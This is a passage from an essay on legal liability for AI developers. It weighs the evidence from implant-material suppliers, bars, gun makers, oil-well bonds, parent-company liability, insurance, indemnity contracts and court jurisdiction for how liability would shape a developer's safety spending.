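Harm to chatbot users resembles malpractice and car accidents in that it happens to identifiable people, a record of the conversation may exist, and the company serves enough users to see patterns. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people a week. A company facing repeated claims over such conversations can measure whether a new safeguard works and estimate how much money it will save. OpenAI also modifies and deploys ChatGPT itself, so it cannot leave the safety work to another company.

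Researchers would struggle to repeat the studies of doctors, which compared patients in different states. A hospital in Texas treats patients under Texas law, but B sells the same model everywhere. If California raised B's liability and B responded with a better safeguard, users in Texas would probably get it too. Comparing the states would then show no difference, which could wrongly suggest that the law had no effect. Researchers would do better to study deployers that work in a single state, such as clinics or landlords using AI.

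Liability's effect on the risk of a $1 billion cyberattack is much harder to measure. Suppose liability cuts a developer's yearly chance of causing such an attack from 2% to 1%. Researchers compare ten developers under the liability rule with ten without it for 20 years, which is far longer than frontier developers have existed. On average, the first group would cause two attacks and the second would cause four. But about 27% of the time, chance would produce a tie or more attacks in the group facing liability, so the result would be weak evidence even though liability had halved the risk.

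B's managers would have the same difficulty as the researchers. A hospital that neglects safety will probably see injuries and claims within a few years. B could skip the $4 million precaution for a decade and still have an 82% chance that nothing would happen. A manager who wanted to save money could then point to the clean record. To prove that liability makes a developer prepare for such an attack, researchers would have to look at what it spends, what it tests and which releases it delays. Companies publish little of this, though the Illinois audits will let outsiders see some of it.

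## What happened when suppliers were sued for harm further down the chain

B supplies something that other people alter, sell on and misuse, so it has more in common with a plastics company, a bar or a gun manufacturer than with doctors and drivers, who usually harm people directly. Victims have sued all three kinds of supplier over harm that somebody else caused, and the results varied considerably.

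### Five cents of plastic in a jaw implant

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved its product in 1983 and surgeons liked it, but several years later they noticed that the implants were breaking up and that patients were losing bone. Vitek filed for bankruptcy in June 1990. Patients who could no longer collect from Vitek sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of raw material for each implant.

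*When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) reports 651 lawsuits against DuPont over jaw implants, involving 1,605 implant recipients and their spouses. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost over $40 million. The company had earned a few thousand dollars in total from the implants.

DuPont had thought it was safe from liability. The component-parts rule usually protects the supplier of a sound general-purpose material, and since the 1950s DuPont had told device makers that its materials were not made for medical use and that they must rely on their own medical judgment. The rule did protect DuPont in the end, but the defence was of little use because it cost $40 million to establish and the sales had earned DuPont only a few thousand dollars.

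Other suppliers, including Dow Chemical and General Electric, were sued over silicone breast implants in the same years. DuPont then refused to sell materials for permanent implants of any kind, and Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits. Many of those that kept supplying them required the buyer to indemnify them and to prove it had the insurance or assets to do so.

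Leaving cost these companies almost nothing, because their polymer revenue from implants was only 0.005% of their polymer revenue from other industries. Galasso and Luo use a simple model to show when a supplier will leave. Suppose the most that device makers would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between $0 and $1, and that the material costs nothing to produce. At a price of p dollars, a fraction 1 − p of them buy. If each sale adds an expected legal cost of l dollars, the supplier's profit is (p − l)(1 − p), which is highest when p = (1 + l)/2.

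| Expected legal cost per unit | Most profitable price | Device makers that still buy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.50 | 50% |
| $0.40 | $0.70 | 30% |
| $0.80 | $0.90 | 10% |
| $1 or more | None | None |

At first, the supplier passes the legal cost on through higher prices, and some customers stop buying. Once that cost reaches the most that any customer would pay, the supplier can't sell at a profit and leaves that market. It still earns the same profits from carmakers and textile firms.

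### Fewer implants, but no better plastic

To measure the withdrawal's effect, Galasso and Luo compared American patent applications from 1985 to 1995 in fields made up mostly of implants with those in other medical device fields. They left out jaw and breast implants so that the failed products themselves would not drive the result. After 1990, the average implant field produced 0.56 fewer patents a year than the 1.54 expected from the other fields, a fall of 36%. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers left.

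The researchers found no significant drop in implant operations relative to other procedures, which is evidence that patients had not simply become afraid of implants. American firms also cut their implant patenting significantly more than foreign firms, which faced the same American patients but could more easily buy materials abroad. Both findings suggest that the shortage of materials was an important cause. Applications to the FDA for high-risk implants also fell, by about half in one estimate.

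DuPont and its competitors could not easily tell safe implants from dangerous ones, so they stopped supplying both. Implant patents fell at both small and large firms, and among both the most and the least valuable inventions. Polymer patents did not change significantly, even at DuPont. The lawsuits therefore did not discourage the suppliers' own research, but there is also no sign that they prompted a search for safer materials.

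This is probably the best evidence for Ball's and Ramakrishnan's fear that suing the developer will deprive other people of useful models. Galasso and Luo say the same thing could happen in artificial intelligence, because large suppliers serve many start-ups that would go bankrupt if sued. They estimate that the lost devices were worth at least $4.1 billion a year, but they describe the figure as illustrative, and it does not fully account for injuries the devices would have caused.

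The effects of lawsuits are sometimes narrower. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, a later study of leading device firms by Galasso and Luo, found that suits reduced new products in the type of device at issue, including those from firms that had not been sued. Other types of device were unaffected, and patenting did not slow. An implant maker sued over one device can still sell its others, whereas a supplier that leaves the market withdraws its material from all of them.

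### What Congress changed in 1998

The *Biomaterials Access Assurance Act* (U.S. Congress, 1998) restricted these suits in state and federal courts. A supplier is now generally liable for harm from an implant only if it made or sold the implant, or if it caused the harm by providing material that did not meet the contract or agreed specifications. Congress stated that the Act does not protect negligent suppliers, and in limited cases a court can bring a dismissed supplier back into a suit.

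The procedural rules may have mattered more to suppliers, since they had nearly always won anyway. A supplier can ask for early dismissal, and the judge decides from the written pleadings and sworn statements. Until then the plaintiff gets almost no discovery. The plaintiff must also sue the implant's manufacturer where possible, and can't go after the supplier alone just because it is richer. (The Act excludes people who say that silicone gel in a breast implant harmed them.)

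A year later, Clinica's *New law taking time to improve availability of biomaterials to device manufacturers* reported only a modest improvement in supply. Implant patenting by American firms took four or five years to return to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo treat this recovery as suggestive evidence that the Act helped, because device makers had also found other materials and offered suppliers stronger indemnities. By 2016 suppliers had used the Act in five cases and won all five.

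If a legislature gave B the same protection, B would usually escape a suit over F's assistant unless the base model failed to meet its specifications. The stranger could still sue if B had promised F that the safeguards would survive ordinary fine-tuning and they did not, so B could avoid such a suit by promising less.

The comparison is also imperfect because a regulator still oversaw the companies that built implants. Congress relied on the requirement that device makers show the FDA their products are safe and effective, but F needs nobody's approval to release a programming assistant. If the law shielded B, the stranger could sue only a start-up that has no money and no regulator checking its work.

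### What a bartender can see

Dram-shop laws let people sue a bar for harm caused by a customer, typically one who was obviously drunk or underage when served. By January 2009, 44 states and the District of Columbia had such laws, according to Carrier Management (2013).

A bar that serves a customer who then drives drunk is much closer to the misuse than DuPont was. A bartender can hear a customer slurring, ask for proof of age, refuse the next drink and call a taxi. Refusing costs the bar the price of a drink. But the bartender may not know how much the customer drank elsewhere or whether the customer came by car.

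Bars also have a reason to ignore irresponsible serving. *Precaution, compensation, and threats of sanction*, a study of bar owners and their employees, found that staff earned more when they served in ways that could lead to drunk driving, but were less likely to behave irresponsibly where the owner thought a lawsuit was likely.

For *Liability, Risk Perceptions, and Precautions at Bars* (Sloan, Liang and colleagues, 2000), interviewers asked 778 owners and managers in 48 states how likely they were to face a lawsuit or an official penalty if they served a minor or an obviously drunk adult. State law affected these expectations, most clearly for lawsuits. Owners who thought the risk was high also took more precautions. The survey is useful because most studies of deterrence look only at laws and accidents, without measuring the expectations and precautions that might connect them. But it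 can't rule out that naturally cautious owners both worry more about lawsuits and run safer bars.

Other studies have looked at road deaths. According to the summary table in The Community Guide's *Preventing Excessive Alcohol Consumption*, Chaloupka and colleagues (1993) compared 48 states from 1982 to 1988 and found that dram-shop laws were associated with 2.5% fewer drivers killed late at night and 3.7% fewer killed after drinking. Sloan and colleagues linked the laws to 4.4% fewer road deaths among people aged 25 to 64 and 6.7% fewer among those aged 18 to 20. A systematic review found a median fall of 6.4% in alcohol-related crash deaths across its studies.

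Texas provides a more direct test of lawsuits. Plaintiffs filed major cases against businesses that had served drunk drivers in January 1983 and November 1984. Wagenaar and Holder (1991) tracked single-vehicle nighttime crashes that caused injuries, a common stand-in for drunk driving, and compared Texas with the other 47 contiguous states. These crashes fell by 6.5% after the first filing and by another 5.3% after the second. The drops came when the suits were filed, probably because the publicity alarmed bar owners. Part of the effect faded, but some of it lasted.

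*Alcohol Policies and Highway Vehicle Fatalities*, by the economist Christopher Ruhm, casts doubt on these numbers. It used the same states and years as Chaloupka and colleagues and found that the estimated effects of alcohol policies changed with reasonable changes to the statistical model. In his preferred models, most of the regulations had little or no effect. States often passed such laws while local campaigners were already working against drunk driving, and a study that leaves out the campaigns may attribute their effect to the law. The Community Guide nevertheless cites Ruhm's work for a 7.5% fall in night-time deaths, which suggests that the result depends heavily on which of his models is used.

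A modest effect is therefore more believable than a large one. If liability cut the $20 million of yearly expected harm from B's model by 6.4%, it would prevent about $1.3 million a year, compared with the $10 million that the $4 million precaution would prevent.

Who can sue also matters. Stout and colleagues (2000), another study in the Community Guide's table, found that dram-shop laws slightly reduced drunk driving but had no clear effect on heavy drinking. Perhaps bars got people home safely without selling them much less. Where states also let adult drinkers sue the bar over their own injuries, heavy drinking and drunk driving became more likely. A right for strangers to sue B would not make U less careful in this way, but a right for careless users to sue might.

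### Gun makers and gun dealers

From the late 1990s, American cities sued gun makers and dealers over the cost of shootings. Congress ended most of these cases with the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005, which bars civil suits against makers and sellers over harm from a third party's criminal misuse of a gun. The main exceptions cover:

- a seller that negligently entrusts a gun to a dangerous person, or is negligent because it broke a safety statute;
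- a maker or seller that knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if this is a proximate cause of the harm;
- a defect that injures someone when the gun is used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way, although if somebody committed a crime by firing it deliberately, the law treats that act as the only proximate cause.

Mexico tried to use the second exception in 2021, when it sued seven American manufacturers and a distributor, claiming that they had aided dealers who illegally sold guns to traffickers for Mexican drug cartels. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) the US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Mexico had not identified particular criminal dealers that the manufacturers chose to help, and the manufacturers mostly sold to wholesalers, who supplied the dealers. The court held that failing to police the dealers did not amount to aiding them. It relied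 on the Twitter case, in which the platform had treated Islamic State like its other users.

A similar shield would give B the same reason not to work closely with F that *Garcia* does. But the exception leaves room for state law. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court let families of children killed at Sandy Hook school sue the maker of the rifle under a state law on unfair marketing, and the maker's insurers settled for $73 million in 2022.

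Dealers are in a better position than manufacturers to notice a crime. In a straw purchase, someone who can legally own a gun buys it for someone who can't. A clerk may see one customer choose the gun and another fill in the form. In 1998 Chicago police sent undercover officers to make such purchases, and the city then sued the dealers that had made the sales.

The stings and the lawsuit came so close together that it is hard to attribute any change in the dealers' behaviour to the lawsuit alone. Dealers may have feared prison or bad publicity more than damages. The Illinois Supreme Court dismissed Chicago's lawsuit in 2004.

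New York City relied more on civil suits. In 2006 it sued 27 gun dealers in other states after private investigators made simulated straw purchases, and most of the dealers settled and accepted a monitor. The federal law that shields gun sellers from suits did not stop the cases, because it has an exception for knowingly illegal sales. If those dealers became more careful, the monitors may have been as much the reason as the threat of damages.

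In March 2000 Smith & Wesson agreed to make its dealers follow a code of conduct in return for an end to some of the government lawsuits against it. Gun owners boycotted the company, and its British parent sold it the following year. A manufacturer can use its contracts to control dealers, but it may lose customers if its competitors don't do the same. B would face that problem if it were the only developer to demand safety tests from start-ups like F.

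### When each defendant pays only its own share

In the earlier example of a $100 million award, joint and several liability gave B the strongest incentive to be careful because B had to cover F's share. Research on childbirth suggests that the opposite rule, under which each defendant pays only its own share, can make someone else more careful.

Currie and MacLeod (2008), in *First Do No Harm?*, used the records of millions of American births from 1989 to 2001 to study two kinds of tort reform. Some states capped damages for pain and suffering. Others limited joint and several liability, so that each defendant paid for its own share of the harm. Currie and MacLeod found that limiting joint liability reduced complications of labour and caesarean sections, while capping damages increased them.

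Suppose a birth injury costs $1 million, and a jury puts 60% of the fault on the doctor and 40% on the hospital. Under joint liability, the family can collect all of it from the hospital, and the doctor pays nothing if the hospital doesn't seek reimbursement. If each defendant is liable only for its own share, the family has to claim $600,000 from the doctor. If the doctor could cut the yearly chance of such an injury from 1% to 0.5% by spending extra time worth $2,000, that would save the doctor $3,000 a year in expected damages under separate liability, but nothing under joint liability without reimbursement. A cap on damages just lowers the amount that every defendant owes.

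Insurance weakens this incentive, though, and Frakes and Jena found no significant effect of caps on injuries in childbirth.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2012), in *Accidental death and the rule of joint and several liability*, argue that ending joint liability can make even a judgment-proof party (one too poor to pay the full damages) more careful. Suppose F is such a party, with $5 million in assets. If B can pay the whole award, the victims may not bother to sue F, and B may not bother to recover F's share from it. If B owes only its own share, the victims have to sue F to get any of F's share. F could then lose all its assets, which gives it more reason to test the assistant.

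But B would again expect to bear only 15% of the loss, and would skip the $4 million precaution. A legislature therefore has to decide whose care matters more. In an earlier version of the paper, Carvell and colleagues show that the answer depends on whether anyone can observe how careful the parties are, and on how their actions combine to cause the harm. If B can inspect F's work, joint liability gives B a reason to turn away a careless F, which may make both safer. If F has downloaded the weights, joint liability can change only what B does before release.

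### Seeing, preventing and staying

The evidence that liability made suppliers more careful is strongest for bars, which dealt in person with the customers who later caused harm and earned their income from selling alcohol.

| Supplier | Could it see the misuse? | Could it prevent the misuse cheaply? | Was the market large enough to stay in? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makers of implant materials | Rarely, since other companies designed the implants | Only by refusing to sell | No |
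| Bars | Often | Yes, by refusing a drink | Yes |
| Gun dealers | Often | Yes, by refusing a sale | Yes |
| Gun makers | Mostly from police traces of crime guns | Partly, through contracts with dealers | Yes |

The table covers only a few industries and leaves out some differences between them, such as how closely the police were watching each one. Still, these cases suggest that the effect of state liability on B would depend on how B supplies its model.

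**A hosted model** is the most like a bar. B can read requests, refuse them and close accounts, and it is unlikely to leave because selling access is its main business. But misuse is harder for B to spot than drunkenness is for a bartender, because U can disguise a request for malicious software as homework and D's product may hide who U is. B also has to judge millions of requests automatically, and will refuse some honest ones. Liability should therefore improve B's monitoring, but by less than the example of bars might suggest.

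B might still abandon small groups of customers. Suppose clinics pay B $300,000 a year and add $1 million to its expected damages and legal fees. B could ban medical uses in its terms of service and keep its other customers. Its safety record would improve, but patients would lose the services the clinics had provided with the model, much as patients lost access to new implants in the 1990s.

**A fine-tuning service** gives B more to inspect, because it holds F's training data and the finished derivative. B can run its safety tests on F's version before F releases it, which costs little if the tests are automatic, though covert fine-tuning will still get past some of them. The greater danger is that B will decide F isn't worth serving. A start-up may pay B a few thousand dollars a year and expose it to a lawsuit costing millions, the kind of imbalance that drove DuPont out of supplying implant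 materials. Suppliers of those materials could stay in the market by demanding indemnities and proof of insurance, but the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill would void such indemnities for frontier developers. B would then have to raise its price, check F's work more closely or refuse to serve F.

B most resembles DuPont when it releases **published weights**. It can't see what U does with F's copy, and it can do little to prevent harm after release. It also earns little directly from giving a model away, so even a moderate legal risk could lead it to stop. But its withdrawal would have much less effect than DuPont's, because F can go on copying the last model it downloaded. When DuPont stopped selling, implant makers had to stockpile what was left, accept harsher terms from the remaining suppliers or look for other materials.

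## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

The calculations so far assume that B can pay whatever a court orders. Suppose instead that everything B owns is worth $200 million. If its model causes a $1 billion harm, B loses the $200 million and the victims are left with $800 million in uncompensated losses. The $4 million precaution cuts the yearly chance of that harm by one percentage point, so it saves B at most 1% of $200 million, or $2 million. B would not buy the precaution even if a court were certain to hold B liable for the whole loss.

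*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that a company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause takes too little care and also does dangerous things it shouldn't do at all. Shavell's example is an electric utility worth $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. B might do the same with a model. Even after the precaution, $10 million a year of expected harm remains, but B would expect to pay only $2 million of it, so it would release the model for a profit of $5 million a year.

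### Why negligence can work better on a poor company

If B takes the precaution, it owes nothing under a perfectly applied negligence rule, whereas under strict liability it is only less likely to have to pay. Shavell showed that a company therefore starts to take proper care at a lower level of wealth under negligence than under strict liability. The table assumes a perfectly applied negligence rule, and that B always has to pay if it is careless.

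| What B has to lose | Yearly saving under strict liability | Yearly saving under negligence | Worth $4 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $2 million | Under neither |
| $200 million | $2 million | $4 million | Just, under negligence |
| $400 million | $4 million | $8 million | Just, under strict liability; yes, under negligence |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Under both |

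This weakens Weil's case for strict liability where developers are poorly funded, but only for precautions that a court would demand.

Shavell assumed that care takes effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reaches the opposite result, more care under strict liability, when care costs money. Victims cannot take money that a company has already spent on safety, so the precaution is slightly cheaper for a company that expects to lose everything if an accident happens. In the running example, the discount on the $4 million precaution is worth only about $40,000, because an accident has a 1% chance of happening in a given year.

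### A large laboratory and a small modifier

Suppose F again has $5 million. The $4 million precaution would save F at most $50,000 a year under strict liability. F would still run an automatic safety test that cost $20,000 and halved the risk, but would ignore almost anything more expensive.

The largest frontier developers, by contrast, can pay for the harm from a $1 billion cyberattack, so limited wealth doesn't weaken their incentive to prevent one. Investors have valued several of them at hundreds of billions of dollars, and in September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

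Liability gives a developer less incentive to prevent harms much larger than its assets. Suppose a developer with $100 billion to lose could halve a 0.1% yearly chance of an engineered pandemic that would cost $10 trillion. That would prevent $5 billion a year of expected harm but save the developer only $50 million a year, so the developer would spend at most a hundredth of what the precaution is worth.

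Even the $100 billion overstates what a court could collect. A private valuation is based on the price that investors agreed to pay for a small stake, and it would probably collapse after a disaster. Judges also sometimes find ways to limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability unfair, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out.

### Texas makes oil drillers post bonds

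Two studies measured what companies do when they can avoid paying for some of the harm they cause. One concerns oil and gas wells. An operator that goes bankrupt can leave its wells unplugged, which may pollute groundwater and leaves someone else to pay for the plugging. A 2001 Texas law required every operator to put up security, usually a bond under which another company pays if the operator doesn't. The bond for an operator with up to ten wells was $25,000, according to McFarland's *RRC Sunset Review Part III*. *Risky business* (American Economic Association, 2019) explains that bond sellers base their prices on an operator's finances and safety record.

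In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, Boomhower (2019) used Texas's records to study the effects. Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so operators could not choose when to comply. Boomhower could therefore compare the oil and gas output of operators that already had bonds with that of similar operators not yet required to have them.

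| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Operators leaving the industry during that year | Up by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10% |
| Output of the smallest 80% of operators | Down by about 5% |
| Abandoned, unplugged wells per lease among departing operators | Down by 65% |
| Violations of water protection rules | Down by about 23% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down by 69%, or 51% when compared with Louisiana |

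The small operators, who had been most able to escape liability through bankruptcy, reacted most. Boomhower estimates that 28% of the smallest fifth left in the year the rule took effect, up from about 17% the year before, while the rate among the largest fifth stayed at about 7%. Violations fell among small operators but not among large ones, which makes a general improvement in drilling a less likely explanation for the results. The blowout figures are weaker evidence because Boomhower could not reliably match blowouts to individual operators.

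Part of the improvement came from the worst operators closing rather than reforming, and most of their production passed to larger companies with better records. If a state required F to post a bond, some start-ups would probably close too, and larger companies might take over their customers.

But a Texas bond seller could look up roughly what it costs to plug a well, and nobody has a comparable figure for a malicious program. Companies can also transfer their wells. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, found that low-revenue wells were especially likely to pass to low-revenue companies, and that transferred wells were less likely to be plugged. B could similarly license a risky model to a company with few assets.

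### When parent companies stopped paying for their subsidiaries

B could also put the risky work in a subsidiary. A parent company normally does not pay its subsidiary's debts, so a subsidiary with few assets can be judgment-proof even if its parent is rich.

*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) studies a ruling that strengthened parent companies' protection from liability for their subsidiaries' pollution. Under the federal Superfund law, companies responsible for toxic sites must pay to clean them up, at an average cost of $43 million for sites on the national priority list. Before 1998, some federal appeals courts made a parent pay for an insolvent subsidiary's site if the parent controlled the subsidiary or merely could have controlled it. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court held that a parent is liable as an operator only if it operated the polluting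 facility itself.

The ruling changed the law in only some parts of the country, because courts elsewhere already applied a narrow rule. Akey and Appel compared plants in the two areas, including plants with the same parent company and plants that used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, toxic ground pollution rose by 5% to 9% at plants whose parent companies had gained protection, relative to the others.

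Akey and Appel found no significant change in the plants' output or employment, but the plants made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their production processes to reduce pollution. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts, as Shavell's theory predicts. Consistent with these findings, the share prices of parent companies with high exposure to the case rose about 1% around the Supreme Court's oral argument.

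This is better evidence for B than the studies of doctors, because it concerns companies' spending on prevention. It also suggests that managers notice quite technical changes in liability. But chemical leaks are a routine problem that companies can measure, and a rise of 5% to 9% doesn't show how much less a developer would spend to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

A legislature could extend liability to parent companies, or to other companies that have money and some control over the company that caused the harm. Shavell lists this as a remedy, along with criminal penalties. Prison can deter managers whose company has no assets left to lose, but it is a costly punishment.

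### Punitive damages for a near miss

In a 2024 article on catastrophic risk, Weil proposes that courts add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller harm in a way that reveals a risk of a harm too large to insure or compensate. The developer would then pay for part of that risk before a disaster happens.

Suppose a flaw in B's model creates a 1% yearly chance that the model escapes from a test and does $10 million of damage, and a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm from the disaster is $100 million a year. To make B bear that cost through the smaller accident, courts would have to award punitive damages of $100 million ÷ 1%, or $10 billion, each time the smaller accident happened.

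A laboratory worth $100 billion could pay that, and would have a much stronger reason to fix the flaw. B, with $200 million, could not pay it, so the judgment-proof problem would arise again at the earlier stage. The method also fails when no smaller accident comes before the disaster.

There are also serious legal obstacles. Victims would normally have to prove malice or recklessness. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court also held that the Constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation, which suggests a limit of about $90 million here. A state legislature could remove the need to prove recklessness, but not the constitutional limit. Weil's supporters could cite *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the court upheld punitive damages of $10 million on actual damages of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far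 more harm. But that potential harm was to the plaintiff and perhaps some others, not to the whole country.

The jury would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster nobody has seen. If the experts could not tell whether that chance was 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, the right award might be either $10 billion or $1 billion. A developer that expected such an award would have a strong reason to keep near misses secret.

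### Making developers buy insurance

Insurance can cover harm that a developer can't pay for, but such a developer has little reason to buy it. If B bought $1 billion of cover, four-fifths of the premium would pay for losses that victims would otherwise bear. Shavell showed that a company that is indifferent to risk will never buy cover on these terms, and that one that dislikes risk will buy it only if it has enough assets. This supports Weil's proposal to make cover compulsory.

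Suppose B has to insure the whole $1 billion under strict liability, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. If the insurer can check whether B took the $4 million precaution, it charges $20 million a year without the precaution and $10 million with it. B takes the precaution because doing so saves $10 million in premiums, even though B owns only $200 million.

If the insurer cannot check whether B takes a precaution, it charges B the same premium either way, and B saves nothing by taking it. B would then skip even a $1 million precaution with the same effect, which it would have bought without insurance to protect its own $200 million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, concludes that compulsory insurance tends to help when insurers can observe care and may do harm when they can't. An insurer could easily find out whether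 B ran a particular test, but it would have more trouble finding out whether B's managers listen to warnings from staff.

Compulsory insurance could also exclude companies that ought to stay in business. F has only $5 million, so it could not pay a $10 million premium, even if hospitals and small businesses would gain far more than $10 million a year from its assistant. A state could instead require developers to have a minimum amount of assets, which would keep their own money at risk. But Shavell found that the best minimum is always less than the harm a company could cause, because a higher one shuts out too many companies that would do more good than harm.

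A good insurer could restrain an overconfident developer when damages alone cannot. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the developers keenest to release models may be those most confident that the models are safe, even if that confidence is misplaced. Such a developer ignores the threat of a lawsuit because it never expects one, but it can't ignore a premium based on someone else's estimate of the risk. The same researchers also note that insurers usually cap what they will pay, so no policy would cover the $10 trillion pandemic.

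### A shared fund like the one for nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 tried to solve this problem for nuclear power. The operator of each large American reactor must buy private insurance, and the required amount rose to $500 million in 2024. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute afterwards, up to about $160 million per reactor. The two layers together provide roughly $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide whether to provide more money.

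Six frontier developers could make a similar arrangement. If each promised to pay up to $5 billion after a disaster, up to $30 billion would be available to victims, and no developer would have to pay premiums on that sum in advance. Each developer would also have a reason to complain about a careless competitor, because it might have to help pay for the competitor's disaster.

However, the sharing weakens each member's incentive to prevent harm. A developer that could pay $30 billion by itself would bear only $5 billion of a $30 billion disaster that it caused. The ceiling similarly weakens the incentive to prevent disasters that exceed it. This is tolerable in the nuclear scheme because a federal regulator licenses and inspects every reactor. Frontier developers have no such regulator. They are also few, so one disaster might bankrupt several of them by destroying confidence in the whole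 industry. The members would also have to decide whether to pay for harm done with F's altered copy of an open-weight model, which none of them could monitor.

### What insurers would sell in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary business liability policies often do not mention AI, so policyholders can argue that they cover it. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, therefore offered insurers optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude various AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans at that point to use its exclusions.

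Proposed state laws could increase insurers' risk. Law360's *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk* (2026) describes bills that would let people sue over chatbots, AI-generated sexual images and algorithmic pricing, and advises insurers to consider special terms for AI.

Other insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 Lloyd's of London insurers launched a policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for companies facing claims over mistakes by an AI tool. It pays only if the tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. For example, a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85% might qualify. The policy suits D, whose product does one job that an insurer can test, but it suits B much less because B's model can cause a disaster without any drop in performance.

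The sums developers have available to pay for harm also look small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained insurance cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Even $300 million would pay for less than a third of the harm in the running example. According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle possible claims.

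Insurers can price some risks without loss records by using tests, expert estimates and experience from related fields such as cyberattacks, but the result may be too vague to guide anyone. If experts put the yearly chance of B's $1 billion harm between 0.2% and 5%, a fair premium could be anything from $2 million to $50 million. An insurer will charge towards the top of that range to protect itself, and may not trust its estimate enough to offer B a $10 million discount for one precaution.

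A single flaw could also hit many customers at once. Suppose an insurer sells $10 million of cover to each of 1,000 companies that use B's model. One bad update to the model could bring claims from all 1,000 in a week, totaling up to $10 billion. Car crashes, by contrast, mostly happen independently, so a motor insurer can predict roughly how many it will pay for.

Whether insurers will demand safety measures is also uncertain. Armilla's insurers assess the tool before covering it, and Texas's bond sellers considered drillers' records. But van der Merwe and colleagues note that some researchers think people often overstate insurers' willingness to monitor their customers. An insurer can protect itself more cheaply by lowering the coverage limit or excluding the risk. If it does, B keeps whatever incentive it had before and the victims gain nothing.

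### Who finally pays under the contracts

B's contracts with F, D and U cannot take away the stranger's right to sue, because the stranger never agreed to them. The contracts can still determine who bears the cost after the stranger has been paid.

Under their standard business terms in 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to cover customers against claims that their services infringed someone's intellectual property. OpenAI's promise excluded infringement that resulted from a customer's fine-tuning, and neither company made a general promise to cover physical injuries or damaged computers. In return, OpenAI's customers promised to cover claims that arose from their own applications or from breaking its rules. Anthropic's customers made a similar promise about their data and about uses that broke its terms. Both companies generally limited what either side could recover from the other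 to the previous 12 months' fees, with exceptions that included these indemnities. Large customers can often negotiate different terms. OpenAI's consumer terms limited its liability to a user to $100 or the past year's fees, whichever was greater.

Suppose D signed terms like these and paid B $200,000 last year. If the stranger wins $20 million from D, D can recover at most $200,000 from B under the contract, even if B's model was the main cause of the harm. D might still have a contribution claim under tort law, depending on the state and on how broadly a court reads the limit.

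Now suppose the stranger sues B and wins $100 million over F's assistant, and F has promised to indemnify B for such claims. F has only $5 million, so B still loses at least $95 million and keeps nearly all of its incentive to take the $4 million precaution. If F were a large bank, B could recover the whole $100 million, and the precaution would save it nothing. The bank might then insist on the precaution or choose a safer model, but only if it could judge how safe B's model was. A ban on these indemnities, like the one in the Future of Life Institute's product liability bill, would therefore change B's behaviour most when its customers are rich and hardly at all when they are start-ups like F.

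## Whether one state can bind a national or foreign developer

Suppose B is a Delaware company headquartered in San Francisco, F and D are in Texas, and the stranger's computers are in Rhode Island, which has just passed a strict liability statute for AI. The statute matters to B only if a court can apply it to B and no federal law overrides it.

### Which court can hear the case

A court needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. The stranger can always sue B in Delaware or California, because a company must answer any claim in the state where it is incorporated or has its main office. A Rhode Island court can hear the case only if B deliberately did business in Rhode Island and the claim relates to that business.

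*Ford v. Montana* (2021) helps the stranger. Ford argued that courts in Montana and Minnesota could not hear suits over two crashes because it had originally sold the cars elsewhere. The US Supreme Court disagreed, since Ford advertised, sold and serviced the same models in both states. If B sells access to its model in Rhode Island, it will likewise struggle to contest jurisdiction there on the ground that U's copy came through Texas.

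But B may have no customers of its own in Rhode Island. In *J. McIntyre v. Nicastro* (2011), an English company sold metal-cutting machines through a distributor in Ohio, and one machine injured a worker in New Jersey. The Supreme Court held that New Jersey's courts had no jurisdiction over the company, though no majority agreed on the reasoning. If B's model reached Rhode Island only inside D's product, B could make a similar argument.

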